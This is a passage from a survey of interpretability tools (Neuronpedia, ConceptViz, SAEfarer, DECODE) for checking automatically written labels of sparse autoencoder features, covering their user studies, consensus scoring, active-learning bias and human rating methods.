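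People can still contribute to Neuronpedia's feature pages. The site's guide to these pages, *SAE Features*, describes voting for a label, adding a new one and commenting on a feature. The guide is partly out of date, since it names GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 as the models that write the labels, but in August 2026 Neuronpedia still told users that it might export their labels for researchers to analyse. A visitor to the page for feature 2878 who had not signed in saw the comment section and a button for generating another label with Claude Haiku 4.5, but no votes and no field for adding their own label.

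A user who finds a wrong label can add a better one beside it or explain the problem in a comment. The guide does not describe a way to mark the old label as rejected or to attach the test sentences that refuted it. Unless someone removes the old label, it can still appear in searches, and people who see it there may never open the feature page to read the comment. A vote is even less informative because it does not record whether the voter tested anything.

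### Finding a feature to check

Choosing which features to inspect is left almost entirely to the user. Neuronpedia offers several ways in:

- search the labels for a concept
- enter some text and see which features fire on it
- list the top features for each token of a text, leaving out those that fire too often
- browse an SAE or jump to a random feature

Searching by text is useful because it doesn't depend on the labels. Someone looking for features about deception can enter a passage in which a character lies and find features that fire on it, including features with wrong labels or none. The results will also include features for grammar, punctuation and anything else in the passage, so it helps to try several passages about deception and keep the features that fire on all of them.

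Users can sort the results of a text search by how often a feature fires, how strongly it fires or its density. None of these measures indicates whether a feature's label is likely to be wrong. At one minute per label, checking 50 million labels would take one person about 400 years of full-time work, so users need a way to choose which ones to check.

### From a typed concept to a feature

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that starts from a concept the user wants to find and continues through testing and steering. Li and colleagues showed the tool at IEEE VIS, a visualisation conference, in November 2025. It covers one SAE for each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, about 426,000 features in total, and uses labels that GPT-4o mini wrote for Neuronpedia.

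The search works like this:

1. The user types a concept, and GPT-4o suggests a clearer wording.
2. An embedding model turns the concept and every label into lists of 3,072 numbers, and the tool calculates how similar each label is to the concept.
3. The tool takes the 10, 100 and 1,000 most similar labels across all layers. For each of these three lists, it ranks the SAEs by how many of the labels belong to them.
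4. It averages the three ranks for each SAE and recommends those with the best average.

With $\text{Rank}_K(s)$ for the rank of SAE $s$ on the list of $K$ labels, the average is

$$\text{AvgRank}(s) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{K \in \{10,\,100,\,1000\}} \text{Rank}_K(s)$$

An SAE that ranks first, fourth and fourth gets an average rank of 3. Using three lists stops an SAE from winning on a few very close matches alone.

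The user then picks an SAE and sees its features on a two-dimensional map, grouped into clusters with keywords. The tool places features by the meaning of their labels, so neighbours on the map have similar labels but may behave differently. The recommendations have the same limitation, since they show which layers have the most labels about a concept, but the model may represent it in other layers. A feature with a wrong label will be in the wrong part of the map, and a search for its real concept will probably miss it.

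Users can get around this by selecting a token in a text of their own. The tool then lists other features that fire strongly on that token, whatever their labels.

### Reading the two corners

After choosing a feature, the user can compare its label with its activations on a chart that Li and colleagues call an activation-similarity matrix. Each point is a passage sampled from Neuronpedia's data. The vertical axis shows the passage's rank by the feature's highest activation in it, and the horizontal axis shows its rank by similarity to the label, with the most similar on the right. If the label fits, the points should run roughly along the diagonal from bottom left to top right.

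Five invented passages show what can happen with the label "references to plants". Rank 1 is the highest.

| Passage | Activation rank | Similarity rank | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to water a house plant | 1 | 1 | top right |
| Job losses at a car plant | 2 | 5 | upper left |
| Volunteers plant trees in a park | 3 | 3 | middle |
| Roses and tulips in bloom | 4 | 2 | lower right |
| A ferry timetable | 5 | 4 | lower left |

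Passages in the upper left make the feature fire strongly but have little to do with the label, so they can reveal failures of recall. Passages in the lower right resemble the label but hardly make the feature fire, which points to a failure of precision. In this example, the passages in both corners indicate that the label should say the feature fires on the word "plant", whatever its meaning.

The chart can also make a correct label look wrong, because the tool compares the label with the whole passage, while the feature may fire on a single word of it. For example, if a feature fires on the word "that" and is labeled correctly, the passages will cover many subjects. Their similarity to the label will be close to random, so many of them will fall far from the diagonal.

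Ranks cause another problem. Some passage always comes last, so a passage near the bottom of the chart may still activate the feature fairly strongly, and one at the far left may still match the label. The sample also covers different levels of activation, so it may contain few close negatives on which the feature doesn't activate at all. An empty lower-right corner is therefore weak evidence of good precision. The chart is most useful for choosing which passages to read.

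### The feature for "plant"

Two experts each worked through an example to demonstrate the tool. One typed "plant" and accepted a longer suggestion about cultivation and agriculture, which made more labels count as similar. The suggestion also committed the search to the botanical meaning of "plant" before the expert had looked at any features.

The matches were concentrated in the early layers, and the expert chose layer 4. On the map, feature 983 had the label "references to plants and plant-related topics". It fired most on "plant", "plants" and "planted", and most of the points on its chart were near the diagonal. One point had high activation but low similarity. The expert opened that point's passage and found that "plant" meant a factory.

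The expert then entered new text containing the word "plant", and the activations were consistent with the feature mainly recognising the word itself. The expert next steered the model on a prompt about walking into a beautiful garden. Raising the feature's activation produced more plants and botanical vocabulary. Without steering, the model still wrote about the garden but mentioned fewer plants, and lowering the activation shifted the text towards surroundings and feelings. The expert concluded that the feature is linked to both the word and its botanical meaning.

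This example shows how one unusual passage can change the interpretation of a label, but the evidence for the botanical half of the conclusion is weaker. Li and colleagues do not report a test on text about roses or ferns that avoids the word "plant". Such a test would show whether the meaning alone can activate the feature. The steering prompt was about a garden, so the model was already likely to use the botanical sense. A prompt about an industrial town would have been a harder test, because raising the activation there might have made the model write about factories.

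The other expert searched for "superhero" and tested feature 6610 in layer 11, whose label mentions superhero characters and their stories. The feature fired strongly on superhero names. When its activation was high, the model completed "My favorite hero is" with names such as "Dr. Strange". The expert then looked for other features that fired on "Superman" and "Batman". One, feature 12945, fired most strongly on unrelated subjects. Another, feature 9638, fired on Harry Potter but not on Hercules or Sun Wukong, the monkey king of Chinese legend.

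The expert decided that 9638 is specific to entertainment franchises and that 6610 represents heroes in general. The first conclusion follows from the tests, but the second would follow only if 6610 also fired on Hercules and Sun Wukong. In this example, the paper reports those results only for 9638.

ConceptViz does not appear to have a place to store what either expert found. Li and colleagues write that users can confirm or challenge the automatic labels, but they describe users doing this by exploring, and none of the tool's six panels saves a corrected label. The next person to search for "plant" would see the same label on feature 983 and have to discover the factory sense again.

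### Twelve students try ConceptViz

Li and colleagues also tested the tool on 12 undergraduate and master's students in computer science. All had taken part in research on language models and knew something about SAEs, and three had experience with explainability research. Each session had four parts of 20 minutes:

1. an introduction and practice with the tool
2. a set task, to find the one feature most relevant to "negative emotions"
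3. free exploration, in which the student had to find and validate at least one feature for a concept of their choice
4. a questionnaire and an interview

The students rated ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| What the statement was about | Average |
|---|---|
| Building and refining a concept search | 4.50 |
| Finding the relevant SAE | 4.58 |
| Understanding how features are distributed on the map | 4.50 |
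| Understanding a feature's meaning from its details, including the matrix | 4.42 |
| Checking a feature against new text | 4.42 |
| Seeing the effect of steering | 4.58 |
| Support for the whole process | 4.67 |
| Ease of learning | 4.33 |
| Ease of use | 4.58 |
| Willingness to use it again | 4.67 |

Of the 120 ratings, 116 were 4 or 5, and the other four were neutral. Two of the neutral ratings were for checking features against new text. In the interviews, one student valued seeing passages where activation and similarity diverged, and another said that users sometimes needed several attempts at steering to learn anything useful. A third wanted the tool to recommend labels and representative sentences, to save time.

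The study had no comparison condition, such as the same tasks on Neuronpedia or on a version of ConceptViz without the matrix, so the ratings cannot show whether the new displays helped. The students also did not rate the matrix separately.

The paper reports students' ratings and comments, but not their accuracy. It does not give the number of students who found a suitable feature for negative emotions, how long they took, or whether the features they validated would have passed further tests. A student who accepted a wrong label after 20 minutes could still have given the tool top ratings. Li and colleagues write that the tool helps researchers build more accurate mental models of features, but the study did not measure that. They acknowledge that people new to SAEs might find the tool harder to use and that guided tasks are simpler than real research.

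### Tools for prompts and for classifiers

*Exploring the neural landscape* (Woodman, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier tool, NeuronautLLM, which labels neurons instead of SAE features. It is designed to find the neurons that most influence a model's response to a user's prompt and to show them with their labels. Two experts reviewed the tool, and five took part in interviews and usability tests. The abstract presents the tool as a way to explore a model and does not mention correcting labels.

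*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a September 2026 interface for studying models that sort texts into categories. In the main example, the model sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech, and its SAE has 6,144 features. Users read a feature's activating examples, work out what the feature represents and test the idea on new text. SAEfarer shows no machine labels, so users have none to challenge and can't be influenced by one when they read the examples.

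The tool does help users decide which features to inspect. A user can ask, for example, for features linked to science articles that the model wrongly puts under Business. For each feature, the tool takes the articles on which it fires and calculates

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{articles predicted Business that are really Sci/Tech}}{\text{all articles on which the feature fires}}$$

Features with the highest share come first. If a feature fires on 200 articles and 60 of them have this error, its share is 30%. A feature that fires on only three articles could reach 100% by chance, so users also need to check the table of features to see how often it fires. Kerrigan and colleagues caution that the ranking reflects correlation and does not establish that a feature causes the errors. The ranking also ignores how strongly a feature fires. One of their features fires most strongly on articles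 about nuclear weapons and more weakly on articles about international conflict in general, and the ranking counts both equally.

Five PhD students in interpretability or explainability tried the tool for 30 minutes each, after a tutorial and practice questions. On a standard usability questionnaire, they gave it an average score of 79 out of 100, which counts as "good". This study had no comparison condition either, and the published results include only feedback and usability scores, so they don't show whether the students interpreted features correctly.

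The students complained that the tool showed only a few words around each strong activation. They often wanted the whole article, and without it they sometimes could not tell what a feature represented. Copying the words into the test box did not always reproduce the activation, because the activation also depended on text outside the excerpt. On a page with machine labels, a user could mistake that failure for evidence against the label.

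| Tool | Machine labels | How it helps users choose components | Ways to dispute a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | often several per feature | search, sorting and browsing | add a label, vote or comment |
| ConceptViz | one per feature | similarity of labels to a typed concept | none described |
| NeuronautLLM | yes | influence on the response to a prompt | none described |
| SAEfarer | none | links to a classifier's predictions and errors | no label to dispute |

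None of these tools ranks features by how likely their labels are to be wrong. ConceptViz already calculates most of what a simple ranking would need. It could measure how well activation and similarity agree for every feature and list the worst matches first. However, correct labels for features that fire on single words would often appear near the top.

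## Choosing which labels people check and extending their verdicts

Checking the labels of all 16,384 features in a small SAE would take one person about 273 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, at a minute per label. Someone who plans to use only ten features can check those ten and ignore the rest. To judge the whole set, people need to check a sample and have some way of extending their verdicts to the features nobody has inspected.

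Kim and colleagues built DECODE, an interactive system that helps interpretability researchers choose which labels to check and extend their verdicts. They tried it on all 16,384 features of an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, the system has 20 activating examples, five from each of four activation levels, and three labels, written by Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each label has a detection, fuzzing and embedding score.

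### Three stages and five categories

A low score can result from a problem with either the feature or the label. DECODE tries to determine which by asking the user one question at a time.

In stage 1, the user checks whether two features divide a single concept arbitrarily, as can happen with feature absorption. There are about 134 million possible pairs, so the system first compares the features' decoder directions and shows only pairs whose cosine similarity is above 0.40. The user reads the activating examples of both features together. In one pair, feature 13143 fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while feature 13256 fired on "state". Feature 13143 seemed to cover every such word except "state", which is an arbitrary division. Both labels were accurate, so either feature's page would have looked fine on its own.

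Stage 2 tests whether the labels fit. Features whose average score is below 0.35 fail automatically. For the others, the user looks for a pattern in the activating examples, compares it with the three labels and finally looks at the scores.

In stage 3, the user looks for the cause of the failure by searching the examples for a pattern that none of the labels mentions. The display shows the examples twice, once with repeated wording marked and once with passages of similar meaning marked. By the end, every feature is in one of five categories.

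| Category | Meaning | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent Splitting | two features divide one concept without a meaningful boundary | retrain the SAE |
| Well-Explained | the labels capture what the activating examples share | keep the feature |
| Missed Syntax | the labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared word ending | write new labels with a better prompt |
| Missed Context | the labels omit a shared topic, field or tone | write new labels with a better prompt |
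| Noisy Activation | the activating examples have no coherent pattern | filter the feature out or retrain the SAE |

DECODE does not make any of these repairs. It also has no category for a label that is accurate but hard to read.

### Agreement among explainers

DECODE has no correct labels to compare against, so it uses agreement among the explainers as a sign of reliability. Kim and colleagues took the idea from qualitative research, where several people code the same interviews independently and compare their codes.

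A program splits each label into phrases and groups phrases with similar embeddings. Each explainer has a total weight of 1, which it divides equally among its phrases, so that a long label doesn't count for more than a short one. Let $N$ be the number of explainers, $C_k$ the phrases in group $k$, $|E_k|$ the number of explainers with a phrase in that group, and $w_j$ the weight of phrase $j$. Then

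$$S_k = \frac{|E_k| - 1}{N - 1}\sum_{j \in C_k} w_j$$

$$S_{\text{consensus}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k S_k$$

Suppose the first explainer writes "days of the week", the second writes "names of weekdays" and "calendar appointments", and the third writes "weekdays". The phrases' weights, in order, are 1, ½, ½ and 1. The three phrases about weekdays form a group that includes all three explainers, so the fraction in front of the sum is 2/2 and the group scores 1 + ½ + 1 = 2.5. "Calendar appointments" is in a group by itself, so its fraction is 0/2 and it adds nothing. The consensus is 2.5/3, or 0.83. If the third explainer had written "football fixtures" instead, the weekday group would include only two explainers and score ½ × 1.5 = 0.75, and the consensus would fall to 0.25.

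The formula measures how similar the labels are, so three explainers that make the same mistake get a high consensus. If a feature fires on tokens ending in "u" and none of the labels mention the spelling, all three might describe the same theme that the examples happen to share.

Language models make the same mistakes more often than independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random choices would match 33% of the time. Accurate models shared more errors than weak ones, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions.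 Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

Polling more models doesn't necessarily give more accurate answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same plausible wrong answer.

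These tests had fixed answers, and a label can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer. Three explainers are therefore unlikely to produce the same unusual phrase by chance, and when they do, the phrase probably reflects something in the examples. But it could reflect a coincidence in those examples, or a pattern that holds only for the strongest examples. Agreement is therefore better evidence that a label is a natural reading of the examples than that it describes the feature correctly.

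Low agreement is also ambiguous. The explainers may have disagreed because they received different evidence. Llama was given examples from all activation levels, whereas the other two labels came from Neuronpedia, whose pipelines used different inputs. If a feature is polysemantic, each explainer might correctly describe a different meaning, and the consensus would be close to zero.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that explainers may share biases, and they use the scores as a second check. But Llama did the detection and fuzzing for all three labels, including its own, and scores from a single run are unstable. Van der Ben and colleagues labelled one feature five times, using a different sample of examples each time. The five labels were nearly identical, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. DECODE doesn't use simulation, and the feature's detection score stayed at 0.65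 throughout, but the example still shows that the test needs repeating even when labels agree.

### Typical, uncertain and disputed features

As the user gives verdicts, DECODE trains a classifier to predict the verdicts on the remaining features. It uses a support vector machine, a standard method that can learn from few examples. In its simplest form, the machine calculates

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

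where $x$ is a list of numbers describing a feature and $w$ and $b$ are learned. A positive result means one category and a negative result the other. The method places the boundary, where $f(x) = 0$, as far as possible from the labelled features on either side. A feature close to the boundary is one the classifier is unsure about.

The classifier also helps to choose which features the user sees next, in three phases:

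1. Typical features come first. The program sorts the features into 20 clusters and recommends the one in the densest part of each. Stage 3 uses 30 clusters.
2. Uncertain features follow, starting with those closest to the boundary.
3. Disputed features come last. Two classifiers of other types, a random forest and a small neural network, also make predictions, and the list shows features where the support vector machine is confident but the others disagree.

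In Stage 1, the same procedure chooses pairs of features.

The order of the first two phases draws on *Active Learning on a Budget*, in which Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022) found that typical examples are the most useful when people can label only a few, and unrepresentative ones when they can label many. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, training with ten labelled images chosen for typicality gave 93.2% accuracy, which they describe as a 39.4% improvement over random selection. The third phase exists because a classifier can be confidently wrong about a kind of feature it has never encountered, and searching near its decision boundary would miss the mistake.

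The user decides when to move on, using a chart of how many predictions change after each new verdict. All three experts who tried DECODE found this chart important. One treated a sudden jump as a sign that the latest verdict might be inconsistent with earlier ones. A flat line means further verdicts of the same kind will change few predictions, but the classifier's decision boundary could still be poor.

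### From a hundred verdicts to sixteen thousand

Once the predictions are stable, the user sets a confidence threshold and applies the predicted category to every feature beyond it. The user can then lower the threshold and repeat, or accept the classifier's best guess for the rest. Stage 2 also has a cautious option, which sends all the remaining features to Stage 3. DECODE saves a checkpoint after each batch so the user can undo that batch.

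Labelling in batches works well when a person can see the whole batch. In *cVIL* (2024), an interface for labelling images, a user who wants to mark people with black hair selects a range of pictures, looks at the most doubtful ones and confirms the batch if they all fit. People in its user study labelled more accurately with it than with a more traditional interface. Nobody can judge an SAE feature at a glance, so DECODE's users check only some of the disputed features, then apply categories to thousands they have never seen.

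In Stages 2 and 3, the classifier receives eleven numbers for each feature, which summarise the feature's scores, the consensus among its explainers and its activations. It isn't given the activating examples or the wording of the labels. A propagated verdict is therefore largely a new combination of the automatic scores, adjusted to match one person's judgements. The classifier can detect that a label omits a word ending only if the omission affects those numbers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when different kinds of failure produce similar numbers. Missed Syntax and Missed Context could easily do so, since in both cases the pattern is real but the label describes it incompletely.

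### Three experts, two hours each

Kim and colleagues tested DECODE with three interpretability researchers, whom they call P1, P2 and P3. They had one to three years of experience in the field. After a 30-minute tutorial, each researcher worked through the three stages alone.

| | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 127 | 112 | 132 |
| Judgements by hand, all stages | 138 | 167 | 168 |
| Features with a final manual verdict | 88 | 85 | 106 |
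| *Totals after propagation* | | | |
| Incoherent Splitting | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Well-Explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Missed Syntax | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed Context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Noisy Activation | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |

A judgement took 40 to 55 seconds on average, so a minute per feature is a fair estimate when people only read what is on the screen. P3 wanted to type in new text to see whether a feature would fire. DECODE does not allow this, and such tests would have taken longer.

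The experts agreed that about half of the features were well explained and that most of the rest were noisy, but they disagreed widely about the smaller categories. P2 put six features in Missed Syntax by hand, and P1 put three. The classifier amplified this small disagreement when it extended their verdicts, so P2's total for the category was 17 times P1's, a difference of more than a thousand features.

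All three found Stage 3 the hardest. They suggested splitting its question in two, asking first whether the feature or the explainer was at fault and then what the labels had missed. P3 also found surface patterns easier to overlook than patterns of meaning.

The scores had little influence on the experts. P1 ignored them, and P3 said they hardly affected any decision. P2 used them to confirm favourable verdicts but never changed a verdict because of them. The classifier then extended the experts' verdicts using statistics of the same scores.

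### How accurate the verdicts were

To measure quality, Kim and colleagues compiled reference verdicts for the 233 features that at least one expert had given a final category by hand. One author and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged each feature separately. The author then read the model's reasons and chose the final category without seeing the experts' verdicts.

The measure was macro-F1. For each category, F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$, which here refer to the verdicts and not to the labels. $P$ is the share of features given a category that really belong in it, and $R$ is the share of features belonging in it that receive it. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the five categories:

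$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{c=1}^{5}\frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c+R_c}$$

Every category counts equally, however rare. This prevents a system from scoring well by ignoring rare failures, but it also makes the score sensitive to a few cases. Missed Syntax had 16 features in the reference set and Missed Context had 11, so together they made up 12% of the features but determined 40% of the score.

The comparison also included a baseline without human verdicts, which sorted features by DECODE's default thresholds and scores. When Kim and colleagues combined experts, they used manual verdicts where they existed and settled conflicts by majority.

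| Source of the verdicts | Reference features with a manual verdict | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores alone | 0 | 0.36 |
| One expert | 85 to 106 | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts | 157 to 173 | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts | 233 | 0.62 |

A single expert's result combines manual verdicts, which scored 0.60 to 0.65 on their own, with propagated verdicts, which scored 0.23 to 0.29, below the baseline. Judged by this combined result, one expert appears barely better than none, and three together appear much better than one.

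The group's score of 0.62 is based entirely on manual verdicts, because the reference set consists of the features that the experts had inspected. It is no higher than what individual experts achieved on the features they had inspected themselves. The improvement came almost entirely from replacing propagated verdicts with manual ones, which gave a net gain of 158 correct verdicts over the three sessions, while majority voting added 9. Voting could add little because only 33 features had verdicts from more than one expert.

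For the other 16,151 features in the SAE, the group had only propagated verdicts, whose accuracy the study did not measure. The figure of 0.62 therefore applies to only 1.4% of the features. Single-expert scores are also a poor guide to the whole SAE, because P1 had inspected 38% of the reference features but only 0.5% of all features. This gave manual verdicts about 70 times as much weight in the test as they would have across the SAE.

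### Hard cases in the test set

The propagated verdicts may be better than 0.23 to 0.29 suggests. DECODE's second and third phases look for features that are hard for the classifier, and those features ended up in the reference set. Many of the remaining features may be easier.

*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) explains that when an algorithm has chosen the examples, the usual average error is a biased estimate of the overall error. *Active Testing* (2021) adds that this bias does far more harm in testing than in training. The direction of the bias depends on which examples the algorithm tends to choose, and *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* (2019) shows that the estimate can be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

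There is a standard correction if the selection involves known probabilities. If feature $i$ had a chance $\pi_i$ of entering the sample $s$, and $c_i$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i \in s}\frac{c_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $M$ is the number of features in the SAE. A feature with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times, because it stands for ten like it. The correction cannot rescue DECODE's test. The system ranks features and the user chooses from the ranking, so nobody knows the probabilities. A feature that is far from the boundary and undisputed has almost no chance of being selected after the first phase.

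### The reference verdicts

The reference verdicts also have weaknesses. The author spent about eight hours on them, or two minutes per feature, which is longer than the experts had. But the author saw the same screen as the experts and didn't test the features on new inputs or steer them, so the scores measure how far the experts agreed with one careful reader of the same evidence, not whether a feature behaves as its label says. Kim and colleagues describe the verdicts as the author's interpretation of the categories rather than independent ground truth.

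The language model's part in the reference set is another concern, because people tend to adopt a model's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people assign themes to quotations from community discussions. GPT-4's answers had an average F1 of 0.47 against the majority verdicts of people who worked unaided, and 0.79 against those of people who saw its suggestions first, because their verdicts had moved towards the model's.

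DECODE's procedure was safer because the author judged each feature before consulting Claude's reasons, and Claude was not one of the systems under test. Those reasons could still have moved the reference towards a language model's reading of the examples. It is hard to say whether that would have raised or lowered the experts' scores.

### What the experts caught

The difference between people and scores is clearest in the recall for each category.

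| Category | Scores alone | Single experts |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent Splitting | 77% | 23 to 44% |
| Well-Explained | 84% | 55 to 75% |
| Noisy Activation | 10% | 67 to 87% |

The scores-only baseline put 58% of the noisy features in the Well-Explained category. An auditor who trusted it would accept labels for many features whose examples have no common theme. The experts caught most of these features, but they also rejected more good labels and missed more arbitrary splits.

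Part of the gap on noisy features arose because the baseline accepted any feature with an average score above 0.35, so even a label no better than chance (0.5) would pass. Kim and colleagues had chosen 0.35 as a first filter, to decide which features a person should look at. A stricter cut-off might have caught more noisy features but also rejected good ones. The comparison shows that DECODE's default thresholds are a poor substitute for human verdicts, but it is weaker evidence about how well scores could work with better thresholds.

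The experts' recall also includes propagated verdicts, and their classifiers put nearly half of the SAE's features in the noisy category. A method that labels so many features noisy will catch many of the noisy ones even if it chooses badly.

### Features that only look noisy

By the experts' totals, 84% to 90% of the features that were not well explained were noisy features or arbitrary splits, both of which are problems with the SAE. Kim and colleagues conclude that retraining the SAE, rather than writing better prompts for the explainers, would address most of the failures.

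Most of the verdicts in the totals were propagated, but each expert also marked more features as noisy than as having a missed pattern when judging by hand. P1 marked 16 as noisy and five as having a missed pattern, P2 marked 20 and nine, and P3 marked 25 and six. The experts were choosing from difficult features, so these proportions may not hold for the whole SAE.

A bigger problem is that the Noisy Activation category may be too broad. Kim and colleagues warn that polysemantic and output-centric features may deserve a separate category. A user looking for one pattern across 20 examples of a polysemantic feature could easily see none. With only five examples per activation level, a secondary meaning might appear once or twice and look like noise.

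Output-centric features are even harder to recognise, because DECODE's Stage 3 shows activating examples, phrases from the labels, and scores, but not the tokens a feature promotes or the effect of steering it. Removing all the "noisy" features from an SAE could discard the ones that Arad and colleagues found most effective for steering.

The remedies also differ. Retraining might help with a feature that has no pattern at all, but an output-centric feature may only need a label based on the tokens it promotes, and a polysemantic one may need a label that lists its meanings. Before retraining, it would make sense to check which tokens a few dozen features from the noisy category promote and to group their activating examples by meaning. Until someone does this, the experts' verdicts support the claim that many features have no single obvious pattern in their inputs, but don't show how many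 of those features are useless.

### Reading the labels before the evidence

Users of DECODE can read either the examples or the explainers' phrases first. Experts P1 and P3 formed an idea from the examples before looking at the phrases, while expert P2 read the phrases first.

For feature 10361, P2 read the phrase "missing", searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and decided that the label needed revision. In Stage 3, P2 looked more closely, saw that the examples expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and changed the verdict to Well-Explained. P2 later reversed two other verdicts in a similar way. Kim and colleagues attribute all three reversals to anchoring, which means letting an answer seen first influence how one judges the evidence. They recommend that such tools make users study the evidence before seeing any explanations.

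The episode involves one person and three features, and no experiment compared the two orders. It is also an unusual case of anchoring, because P2 wrongly rejected a good label. The more common worry is that people will accept a bad label after reading it first. That mistake would be hard to find in DECODE's records, because only features that fail Stage 2 are reviewed again in Stage 3. A feature with a wrongly accepted label would have stayed in the Well-Explained category. The lack of reversals by P1 and P3 is therefore weak evidence that their approach protected them from anchoring.

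The advice is still sensible, and following it has few drawbacks. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project in which people and language models classify speakers by what they say, shows annotators the model's answer only after they have recorded their own. The model still helped by sometimes catching examples that people had overlooked, such as an Italian remark that a dish did not look vegetarian. DECODE follows its own advice only in part. Stage 2 places the examples above the explainers' phrases but shows both at once. Stage 1 deliberately places the best-scoring label above each feature's examples as a starting point for interpretation.

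### Checking the propagated verdicts

P1 suggested showing the user a random sample of the features that the classifier was confident about. This would fill the main gap in the study, because a random sample represents the easy features as well as the hard ones. At the experts' pace, checking 100 features would take about an hour and twenty minutes and would measure the accuracy of the propagated verdicts to within about ten percentage points.

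A sample from all features would include very few from rare categories, so it is better to sample each category separately. Suppose a user checks 50 random features from the propagated Well-Explained group and finds that 15 have bad labels. The true share in that group is then probably between 17% and 43%. That error rate might be acceptable for a search tool, but an auditor would want to inspect every feature used in a conclusion. To avoid anchoring, the user should judge the sampled features without seeing the categories the classifier gave them.

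Kim and colleagues also propose sending only borderline features to additional experts and recording the outcomes in a shared codebook, with a few model cases for each category. When experts in their study judged the same features, their verdicts agreed moderately to substantially (a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 to 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The proposal would address their most common disagreement, which was over how much noise to tolerate before rejecting a label. A rule such as "accept the label if at least 16 of the 20 examples match" would make their verdicts easier to compare, although the right number depends on the feature's intended use.

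DECODE shows confirmed verdicts in solid colour and its own suggestions in stripes. A database of verdicts similarly needs a field that records whether a person inspected the feature or a classifier supplied the category. Without that field, users couldn't tell P2's six manual verdicts on Missed Syntax from the 1,181 that the classifier added.

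## How reliably people judge labels

DECODE extends human verdicts to thousands of features, and researchers often defend an automatic score by showing that it agrees with human ratings. Both use human judgement as the standard, but DECODE's three experts agreed only moderately to substantially with each other. Many human studies of labels use crowd workers, who have less training than these experts and spend far less time on each item.

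### Why the strongest examples mislead raters

In a typical crowd study, people see a neuron's label beside the images that activate it most, and rate how well the label matches the images. In *Beyond Top Activations* (CVPR 2026), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues argue that this gives unreliable results. Raters don't see images that activate the neuron only weakly, or images that match the label but don't activate the neuron. Suppose a neuron fires only on dalmatians but is labeled "dogs". Every top image shows a dog, so every careful rater will approve the label, and adding raters would only make the wrong label look better supported.

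The researchers ask raters to judge images instead of the label. Each task shows a label and 15 images, and the rater selects the images that contain the labelled concept. A program then compares the answers with the neuron's activations. Raters aren't told which images activated the neuron, so they can't adjust their answers to make the label fit.

The comparison uses the same correlation as simulation scoring, with human answers in place of a scorer's predictions:

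$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{a}_i\,\tilde{c}_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $a_i$ is the neuron's activation on image $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. The tilde means the program has subtracted the average and divided by the standard deviation. Correlation penalises both labels that are too broad and those that are too narrow, but it needs an answer for every image. For a set of 50,000 images, that would cost about $600 per label.

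### Choosing which images to show

A small random sample takes much less work to label but is often useless. If one image in 1,000 contains the concept, a random sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of containing none of them, which makes it impossible to calculate a correlation.

Importance sampling solves this by drawing informative images more often and then giving each of them less weight. The best choice is to draw each image with a probability proportional to $|\tilde{a}_i\,\tilde{c}_i|$, its contribution to the correlation. The activations are known in advance, but the raters' answers are not. The researchers therefore use SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to guess which images contain the concept. With $p$ for the probability of drawing an image at random and $q_{\text{SigLIP}}$ for the probability based on SigLIP's guesses, the program draws $n$ images from

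$$q(x) = 0.8\,q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x) + 0.2\,p(x)$$

and estimates the correlation as

$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\tilde{a}_i\,\tilde{c}_i$$

The program sets the selection probabilities here, so it can use this kind of correction, which DECODE's accuracy test could not. An image that is ten times as likely to be sampled as it would be at random counts one-tenth as much. The random part of the mixture gives every image some chance of selection and keeps every weight at 5 or below, so one surprising image can't dominate the estimate.

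*Beyond Top Activations* reports that guided sampling reduces the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, but the benefit varies a lot between neurons. With 180 images per neuron and concepts that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly, the estimated correlation was off by 9% on average, compared with 68% under random sampling. With concepts that SigLIP recognised little better than chance, the error was 27% under both methods. Guided sampling therefore helps least with concepts that SigLIP recognises poorly, which are also the ones for which a human judge is most valuable.

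### Pooling noisy answers

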